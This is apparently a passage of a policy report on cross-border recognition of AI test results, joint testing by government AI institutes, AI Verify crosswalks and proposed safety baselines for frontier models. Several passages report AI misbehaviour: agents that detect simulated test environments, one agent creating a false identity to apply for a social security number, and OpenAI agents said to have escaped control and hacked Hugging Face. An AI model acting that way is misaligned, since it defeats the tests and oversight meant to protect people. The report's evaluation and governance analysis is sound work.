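Test results can differ and still be reproducible. If an AI reader flags 96 of 100 ill patients in Singapore, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 90% to 98%, so a Canadian laboratory that finds 93% among another 100 ill patients hasn't contradicted the result. With 1,000 ill patients in each country, the plausible range for the Singapore result narrows to about 95% to 97%. A Canadian result of 93% would then suggest a real difference in the patients, the method or the software.

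### Joint tests by government institutes

The best evidence on whether laboratories agree on AI test results comes from a network of government institutes that was founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government, the members renamed it in December 2025 from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises. Singapore and South Korea added one of their own in June 2026.

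| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks | Languages | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 14 in one test | 9.4 points between laboratories |
| Second, June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests | 10 | Automated judge and humans differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese |
| Third, July 2025 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands | Fraud, data leaks and hacking puzzles | 9 in the fraud and leaks strand | Automated judge and humans differed on up to 41% of tasks |
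| Singapore–Korea, June 2026 | Three unnamed models | 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks | Not compared | 23.3 points between laboratories |

The institutes wanted to compare methods, so no regulator could use these results to approve a product. They are more useful as a record of what goes wrong when several laboratories try to run the same test.

#### The pilot

American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore first got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. The teams traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their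 programs extracted the final number. After corrections, Singapore got 96.2%. The teams could find the error because they shared their code and output logs, which a foreign regulator with only a certificate would not have.

The three teams got different scores on the reading test, though none of them made a mistake. The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, and the other two were closer to what a casual user would get. Either could be the right thing to measure, but a regulator needs to know which one a score measures.

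#### Languages and automated judges

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computer set-ups. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English.

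Another language model also graded every answer, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. Its grades differed from theirs on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. This is a problem for mutual recognition because two countries that use the same automated judge can reproduce each other's results even when those results are wrong.

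#### Agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, led by Singapore, two agents each received 156 tasks per language. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed 46% on average and the other 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it could not finish a harmless task. One automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient.

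The UK led a second strand, in which British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models hacking puzzles. Some of the test environments were faulty. In one puzzle, the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Of 79 easier puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had such mixed results on 39. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can solve a given puzzle. Running each puzzle five times reduced the uncertainty, but running it ten times reduced it little further. The reported results on fraud and data leaks, however, came from single runs.

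#### Two laboratories, same scenarios

The Singapore–Korea exercise comes closest to testing what an importing regulator would want to know. The two institutes wrote 12 scenarios together, such as onboarding a new employee without leaking passwords. They agreed on the scoring criteria and used the same model as judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe.

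| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run in Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run in Korea | Korea's scenarios, run in Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Both laboratories ranked the models in the same order on each set of scenarios, and their results differ by no more than five points in five of the six pairs. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap of 23.3 points is hard to attribute to chance. Both laboratories found the model safe in nearly all of those runs, so they disagreed mainly about whether it had done the task correctly.

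If the two countries had set a pass mark of 50%, Model B would have passed Singapore's scenarios in Singapore but failed them in Korea. On this evidence, a regulator could trust a foreign laboratory's finding about which agent is best more than its pass or fail results.

#### Guidance in 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have started to turn these lessons into common practice. They agree that evaluators should report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests of language models. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to check automated grading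 against human judgement on a representative sample.

The guidance leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system's protections), most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results. Laboratories have had the most trouble in these areas. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

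### AI Verify and its crosswalks

Singapore has gone furthest in building tools that foreign companies and governments can use. Its digital regulator, IMDA, describes AI Verify as a governance testing framework and software toolkit. The software runs technical tests on a model for properties such as fairness and robustness. For what the software can't measure, such as human oversight, the company answers questions and cites documents as evidence. A companion toolkit, Moonshot, tests language models, and Singapore used it in the network's exercises.

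To make its AI Verify testing framework useful abroad, Singapore has published crosswalks with the United States. The first, from October 2023, maps AI Verify onto the voluntary US AI Risk Management Framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes this crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. A second crosswalk, published by NIST (2025), covers risks from generative AI.

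The rows show that such a match can be loose. Under its first heading, the American framework calls for risk-management policies that are in place, transparent and effective. NIST (2023) lists matching items in nine areas of AI Verify, from transparency to human oversight. A company that has dealt with only one of those areas has some relevant evidence but hasn't met the American heading.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, by putting clause numbers side by side. For instance, it matches the standard's clauses on AI policy with item 12.7 of AI Verify. NIST has also mapped the American framework onto ISO/IEC 42001, but it used the standard's final draft, so users need to check the clauses against the published version.

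A crosswalk shows that the people who wrote it think two requirements cover the same subject. It saves the Singapore firm some paperwork, but it doesn't show that the firm does what its documents describe or that the two requirements are equally strict.

Companies that chain crosswalks together may overestimate how much of a standard their tests cover. If AI Verify covers half of an American requirement, and that requirement covers half of an ISO clause, AI Verify may cover none of the ISO clause. A direct crosswalk between AI Verify and the ISO standard is safer than one that goes through the American framework.

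In early 2025, Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran an assurance pilot that matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 companies that tested their applications. The testers found that they first had to work out which risks mattered for each application, that suitable test data rarely existed, and that they often had to check intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Since July 2025, companies have been able to continue this kind of testing in a permanent sandbox with official guidance.

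The pilot was good preparation for judging whether a test is valid, because it examined applications in the setting where people use them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for this approach because people use models through applications built on them. But the pilot didn't measure reproducibility, which would require two testing companies in different countries to examine the same application without seeing each other's results.

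### Accrediting AI testers

Faveri and colleagues propose certification and assurance as the "unifying layer" between AI regimes. That layer would depend on accreditation bodies, which can vouch for an AI assessor only if they have something to check it against.

Accreditors are best equipped to check the bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including what auditors must know and how long an audit should take. American accreditors had begun to approve these certifiers before the standard was published. A hospital in Toronto can therefore give some weight to a management system certificate from Singapore.

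Accreditation bodies can assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods work and to estimate the uncertainty of its results. The equivalent for bodies that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for outside assessment of high-risk AI and lists unsettled definitions among the remaining problems.

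These general standards rely on test methods that have already been described. A laboratory's accreditation lists the methods it covers, but there are few agreed methods for AI. The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to fill this gap. It begins with an overview of AI testing, and committees have been working on further parts, including one on red-teaming. Until detailed methods exist, accreditation can show that a laboratory follows its own procedure carefully, but not that a laboratory abroad would follow the same one.

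European notified bodies are at an early stage too. Those already designated for medical devices have until January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, so the list of European AI assessors is unlikely to be settled before then. Foreign governments that want recognition for their own laboratories have until about then to prepare them.

Accreditors in other fields use proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. This method should suit AI well because software, unlike a blood sample, can be copied exactly. An organiser could send the same version of the X-ray reader and the same set of images to laboratories in ten countries. The network's pilot worked much like this, and it revealed Singapore's low score within weeks.

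### Technical objections and possible replies

#### Prompts and settings

A laboratory's choice of test settings can change a model's score. In the hacking exercise, testers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%. The other model's score hardly changed, probably because other settings limited its randomness. The first model's success rate also fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when testers added instructions to reason in steps, but Seah and colleagues found no significant effect of prompts in their combined statistical analysis.

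A shared protocol can deal with much of this by fixing the model version, settings, length limits and scoring, and by having laboratories register their plans before they begin. Under the network's guidance, scoring should be the same everywhere, but evaluators may adapt prompts to each model when they want to find the most it can do. A regulator worried about misuse would ask for that upper limit, while a hospital would care more about performance in ordinary use, so a test report could give both.

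The objection hardly applies to the X-ray reader, which takes an image instead of a written instruction and normally gives the same answer for the same image. It applies much more to the feature that drafts the radiologist's report. Governments could therefore accept foreign test results for the reader years before they accept them for the drafting feature.

#### Translation

Translating a test can change what it measures. In the second exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by how they would affect Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests meant to be harmful were not harmful under Canadian law. Tests of agents are harder to translate because translators also have to work on the software tools. If they change a name in the task but forget to change it in the tool, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety.

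Native speakers can rewrite prompts for local conditions, and laboratories can check the automated judge separately in each language. Both steps cost money, but an importing country would not have to repeat every test. Vietnam could accept Singapore's tests of a chatbot's general security and add its own tests in Vietnamese. Skipping the Vietnamese tests would be unwise. A 2026 red-teaming challenge with participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries found inadequate protection across languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

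#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. In the third exercise, reviewers of the English runs found at least two cases for one agent and five for the other in which the agent seemed to detect that its environment was simulated. In one case, the agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. Baek and colleagues saw similar behaviour a year later, even though they had disguised local file paths and web addresses.

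Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. The models were from the first half of 2025, and later ones may well do better.

More realistic tests help, as does comparing test results with records of actual use, but neither can prove that a model behaves the same way in both settings. Mutual recognition could make the problem worse, because a fixed, public test used in thirty countries is easier for models to detect and for developers to train for. Laboratories could share the method but keep the questions private and replace them regularly. They would then have to decide how much to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry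 (ISED), calls for enough detail that others can understand and trust the results.

#### Updates after approval

A test result should specify the exact version tested and the events that end its validity. For the X-ray reader, these could include retraining, a new type of scanner or use on children. For the drafting feature, they should also include a change to the underlying language model. The firm may not control that model, so it needs a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes.

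The laboratory could test every new version before release on a hidden set of images from 1,000 confirmed cases, and it would probably notice if sensitivity fell from 96% to 93%.

Continuous monitoring, often proposed as a way to handle updates, detects some failures better than others. In the earlier German example, 10 of 10,000 patients have tuberculosis and the reader raises about 1,708 alarms. If a faulty update cut the reader's sensitivity from 96% to 76%, it would miss two more patients and raise about 1,706 alarms, a change too small to notice by counting alarms. To detect the fault, the hospital would have to follow up patients whose scans the reader had cleared and report later diagnoses to the firm and the regulators.

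#### Access for outside testers

Even a perfect protocol is of little use to a laboratory that can't run the model. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members in the three network exercises and found that the institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and annotated the answers in Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show it running a model in any exercise. The record doesn't show Canada running one either, so the cause isn't simply a lack of money. Either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may omit some work.

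A regulator that has only annotated other people's test results has little basis for judging whether to recognise a foreign laboratory's work. This limited role also affects the quality of the tests. The automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had the least control over the tools.

The exercises also relied heavily on open models, which any institute with enough computing power can run. With closed models, the developer decides who may test, for how long and how deeply. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the model and the computing power, on written terms that last several years, and the freedom to publish its findings. A recognition agreement could also let the importing regulator rerun a sample of the tests. This would cost far less than repeating the whole assessment,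 and the possibility of a check would give laboratories a good reason to keep their logs in order.

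## Could governments agree on minimum safety rules for the most capable models?

Outside laboratories have the most trouble accessing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments are now discussing a safety baseline for these models, meaning a minimum set of requirements that several countries accept and each may add to. Heads of government have led these talks, mostly outside trade agreements.

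Frontier models are a separate case partly because so few companies can build them. On one Saturday in November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). No minister could do that with every company that sells medical software. A baseline could therefore cover most of the danger with only a few signatories, but it could fail if one or two refused to sign.

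Borders also give less protection. A mutual recognition agreement lets the importing country turn a product away. For example, Vietnam can refuse to approve a poor X-ray reader for its hospitals, but that power is of little use against a cyberattack that someone abroad carries out with a stolen model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, has warned that AI incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Her example was OpenAI agents that had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

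Regulators also have to examine the company more than the product. The X-ray reader can harm patients only once a hospital uses it, but a frontier model can do harm before the company sells it, if thieves copy its weights or staff give it too much access to internal systems. Most existing rules therefore call for a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out which dangers it tests for, which results would worry it and how it would respond. Recognition would mean trusting another authority's judgement that the company has a good framework and follows it.

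### What the existing texts require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for Chinese developers in 2025. The G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023, and companies report on it through an OECD questionnaire. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

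| Text | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Security of model weights | Incident reporting | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Before release and throughout the model's life | Compulsory, with exceptions | Compulsory | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company sets limits and may not go beyond them |
| California's SB 53 | The company must publish its method and a summary of results | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | The company must publish its approach | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The company must publish its thresholds, with no express duty to stop |
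| Shanghai framework | Before release | Encouraged | Included | Part of emergency planning | "Red lines" that a model should not cross |
| G7 code of conduct | Throughout the model's life | Encouraged | Included | Companies keep records and share information, with no deadline | None |
| Seoul commitments | Before release and throughout the model's life | "As appropriate" | Included for unreleased models | General information sharing, with no deadline | The company sets limits and promises to stop if it can't stay within them |

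Only the EU and California back their texts with law. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every company that offers such models in the EU, including Meta, which refused to sign the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine offenders up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

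Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including three from China (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). No other text in the table has signatures from both American and Chinese developers. About 20 organisations answered the first round of the G7 questionnaire in 2025. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

Other American measures also differ. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to look for cybersecurity dangers. The order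 rejects compulsory licensing.

China's binding rules concern security and content before a public launch. Its guidance on extreme dangers comes from documents such as the Shanghai framework and one by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Because these documents are only guidance, GCSP overstates their force when it writes that Chinese frameworks "require" testing and rapid incident reports. Chinese law does require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That covers a break-in at an AI company, but probably not a model that behaves dangerously in a laboratory test.

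All five texts expect companies to look for dangers before release and to protect their models' weights. They differ much more on who checks this work. Texts that cover the same subject can also differ in the details. For example, the EU code would give a developer five days to report the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 counts the theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it.

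No text in the table sets a common limit on risk. One company might stop if its model gives a beginner real help in making a known pathogen, while another might stop only if its model can design a new one. Both could meet the Seoul commitments, although the second would release models whose risks the first considers intolerable. A baseline built from these texts would make companies follow similar procedures without making their models equally safe.

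### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree a declaration on frontier models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Others could still sign, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer named the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch government's version also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

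The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments and companies will try to classify incidents the same way and warn one another of serious ones.

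The declaration's signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The Japanese government could thus recognise a European standard for frontier models instead of writing its own, but the declaration doesn't oblige it to do so and doesn't name any standard.

Under the Paris Call, developers agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders test its models for a few days could continue to offer only that. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration has no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part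 in the discussion.

The signatories also match the trade blocs poorly. Three EU countries signed, but the EU itself did not. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which also signed, belong to the CPTPP. No ASEAN country signed, not even Singapore, which has led several of the joint testing exercises.

### The Manchester Compact and the UN proposal

Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

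- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Most governments could accept these aims, because nobody has yet attached a test or a limit to them. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. Those details will show more about the Compact's prospects than the guardrails do. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will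 work for more powerful systems. A baseline that locked in today's methods could give false confidence within a year or two.

Britain will seek this agreement before it passes an AI law of its own, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. That leaves it free to adapt its law to whatever the G20 agrees, but its negotiators will be asking other governments to accept rules that British companies do not yet have to follow.

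The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and the EU. Five CPTPP members also belong to it, but Indonesia is the only member from ASEAN. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 policy documents from 2015 to 2024, produced by the G20 and three regional organisations, and concluded that the G20 brings rivals to agree on minimum baselines. Common themes in the documents include education, gender equality and climate policy. A government gives up little by agreeing that more girls should study computing, but it would give up much more by letting foreigners examine its leading AI company.

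At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

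Guterres can call for a framework but can't make any government join one. But the UN would give a say to countries that face the risks and have no frontier developers. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for shared pools of AI chips to give these countries basic computing power. Without it, they could sign a baseline but would have to rely on other people's test results without being able to check them.

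### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed on less. At a meeting in Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

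After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent described only the military understanding, so the broader one needs confirmation.

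Competition continued alongside these talks. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An administration that thinks this way will check whether any proposed rule would slow American companies more than Chinese ones.

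EU leaders hope the election result has improved the chances of a global agreement. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss the subject with the new Congress but expected it to take time, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Congress could pass rules for American developers, though it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. But it can't negotiate with China or sign an international agreement in his place.

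### The European Parliament's plan

The European Parliament's resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, sets out the fullest plan for linking a baseline to trade. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but the Parliament can veto EU trade agreements, so negotiators have a reason to take its wishes seriously.

#### A worldwide floor

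The European Parliament wants the Commission to seek basic worldwide safeguards against the most serious AI dangers. It suggests doing so through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's ethics framework. Each would leave out one of the main powers, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. All three have also focused mainly on broad principles, so the Commission would need to take the technical content from elsewhere, such as the EU code.

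#### A faster coalition

Beyond minimum rules, the Parliament wants a coalition of like-minded partners to move faster on high standards for safety, transparency, accountability and fundamental rights. Regulators would hold structured talks, and partners would jointly invest in secure computing power and testing facilities. That investment would help the institutes that apparently never ran a model themselves in the joint testing exercises.

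The coalition could make it harder to agree on worldwide minimum rules. The same resolution promotes the AI Act as an international benchmark, so the US or China might suspect that narrow minimum rules were the first step towards the rest of European law. The EU could reduce that suspicion by negotiating the minimum rules separately from the coalition and limiting them to a few named dangers.

#### Technical access for regulators

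The Parliament calls for digital trade agreements that preserve the access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. The source-code exception in the EU–Singapore agreement already preserves much of that access. The Parliament also wants civil society and independent researchers to have access to systems' source code and algorithms. Trading partners will probably resist that, because a company can hold an official inspector to secrecy much more easily than an open-ended group of researchers.

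The Parliament also wants every future digital trade agreement to provide for cooperation between AI regulators. The GDPR's limits on moving test data would still apply.

#### A WTO working group

The last main proposal is a WTO working group on AI, in which members would discuss their rules and share knowledge. The Parliament also wants the Commission to use international standards and the WTO's rules on technical barriers to stop differences between AI laws from becoming unjustified obstacles to trade. The existing committee on technical barriers deals with goods, so a new group would be most useful for AI sold as a service, which includes most frontier models. The group would not be a good place to write a safety baseline, because the WTO works by consensus and its delegates are trade experts who have no means of judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

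### Does shared fear make a narrow floor easier?

GCSP's article argues that governments which disagree on almost everything else still fear the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, which proposes a compact limited to these four. The EU code requires every signatory to assess nearly the same list of risks.

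The argument is partly convincing. To recognise Singapore's rules for the X-ray reader, the EU would have to decide how many missed tuberculosis cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Governments don't have to settle such a question to agree that no company should help a terrorist make a pathogen. A narrow set of minimum rules also threatens fewer established interests, since there is no large industry of national laboratories that would lose business.

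Experts from rival countries can also agree on safety measures. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group with members from Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, among many others. The group agreed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. But the contributors took part as experts, and their conclusions do not represent any country's position.

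Governments and legislators have focused on three of the four dangers. The Paris Call and SB 53 both cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but neither gives manipulation the same prominence. Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four to agree on, because it raises the question of what people may say, which a Chinese regulator and an American judge would answer very differently.

Governments would also have to agree which models the minimum rules cover. GCSP's article suggests a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, while the EU uses 10²⁵. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If they needed only a third as much each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, far below the proposed threshold and barely above the EU's. A fixed number would therefore exempt a growing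 number of dangerous models, which is why the article also recommends regular reviews and a test of capabilities.

Governments that fear the same danger can agree on what to avoid without agreeing on what each should give up. Nearly every country wanted to avoid germ warfare, for example, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons outright. But the treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly two decades afterwards.

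### Do rivalry and secrecy rule out verification?

Guterres has warned that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A safety baseline has the same weakness. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first, and AI companies guard the information that an inspector would need.

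Most governments, even those on friendly terms, could not yet verify a safety baseline at home, let alone abroad. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, researchers and campaigners complain that the most demanding European duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

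Rivals can still agree to inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. That worked because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build a better one. But an inspector who examines a frontier model closely may learn how to train its successor, and anyone who copies its weights has the model itself.

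The difficulty also varies from rule to rule.

| Rule | What a foreign government can check from outside | What it can check only with access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the framework exists and which dangers it covers | Whether staff follow it |
| Report serious incidents | Whether the company reported attacks that reached other countries | Incidents that stayed inside the company |
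| Test before release | Whether the released model shows dangers that the company missed | The earlier tests and what the company did about the results |
| Protect model weights | Very little until stolen weights turn up | The company's defences, which it has to keep secret |
| Stop at a threshold | Whether the company released the model | Whether it continued to train the model or use it internally |

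Governments that distrust each other could agree fairly soon to require published frameworks and incident reports, because cheating would bring little military or commercial advantage. Rules on model weights and thresholds need much more trust. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada might agree on such rules by having their institutes test models together, but the rules would not bind most frontier developers unless the United States and China also joined.

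Incident reporting would also test whether the new channel between Washington and Beijing works. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped its controls and damaged computers in a German hospital, German investigators would want the company's logs, which China's data laws could keep from them. A baseline that required governments to warn one another would help the hospital only if it also specified which records they would share and how quickly.

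## Which forms of agreement have been proposed, and what speaks against them?

For ordinary products such as the X-ray reader, most proposals keep each country's safety limits unchanged and aim to save firms from repeating the same assessment. The savings depend on how many markets a firm sells in and how much of a foreign assessment each market accepts.

### What recognition saves

Suppose a firm sells in *n* markets and each requires an assessment that costs *C*. Without recognition, the firm pays *nC*. If every market after the first accepts a share *s* of the first assessment, the firm pays *C* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)*C*. With invented figures of €100,000 per assessment and ten markets, the firm pays €1 million without recognition, €460,000 if the other nine markets accept 60% of the first assessment, and €190,000 if they accept 90%.

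The firm also has to adapt its product to each market's rules. According to Pelkmans (2023), in *Lowering Regulatory Trade Costs*, these compliance costs are usually a multiple of testing costs. If adaptation costs €300,000 per market in the invented example, the firm spends €4 million in total without recognition and €3.46 million with 60% acceptance. Recognition therefore reduces total spending by only 13.5%, even though it more than halves the assessment bill.

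Bilateral agreements also cost governments money. Ten parties need 45 of them to cover every pair, or one common agreement. The EU and all the CPTPP and ASEAN countries together make 20 parties, which would need 190 bilateral agreements. Suppose each bilateral agreement costs the two governments €3 million to negotiate and run, and saves €60,000 for each product that uses it. The savings would cover the cost only after 50 products. Because many AI systems need no outside assessment, some pairs might never reach that number.

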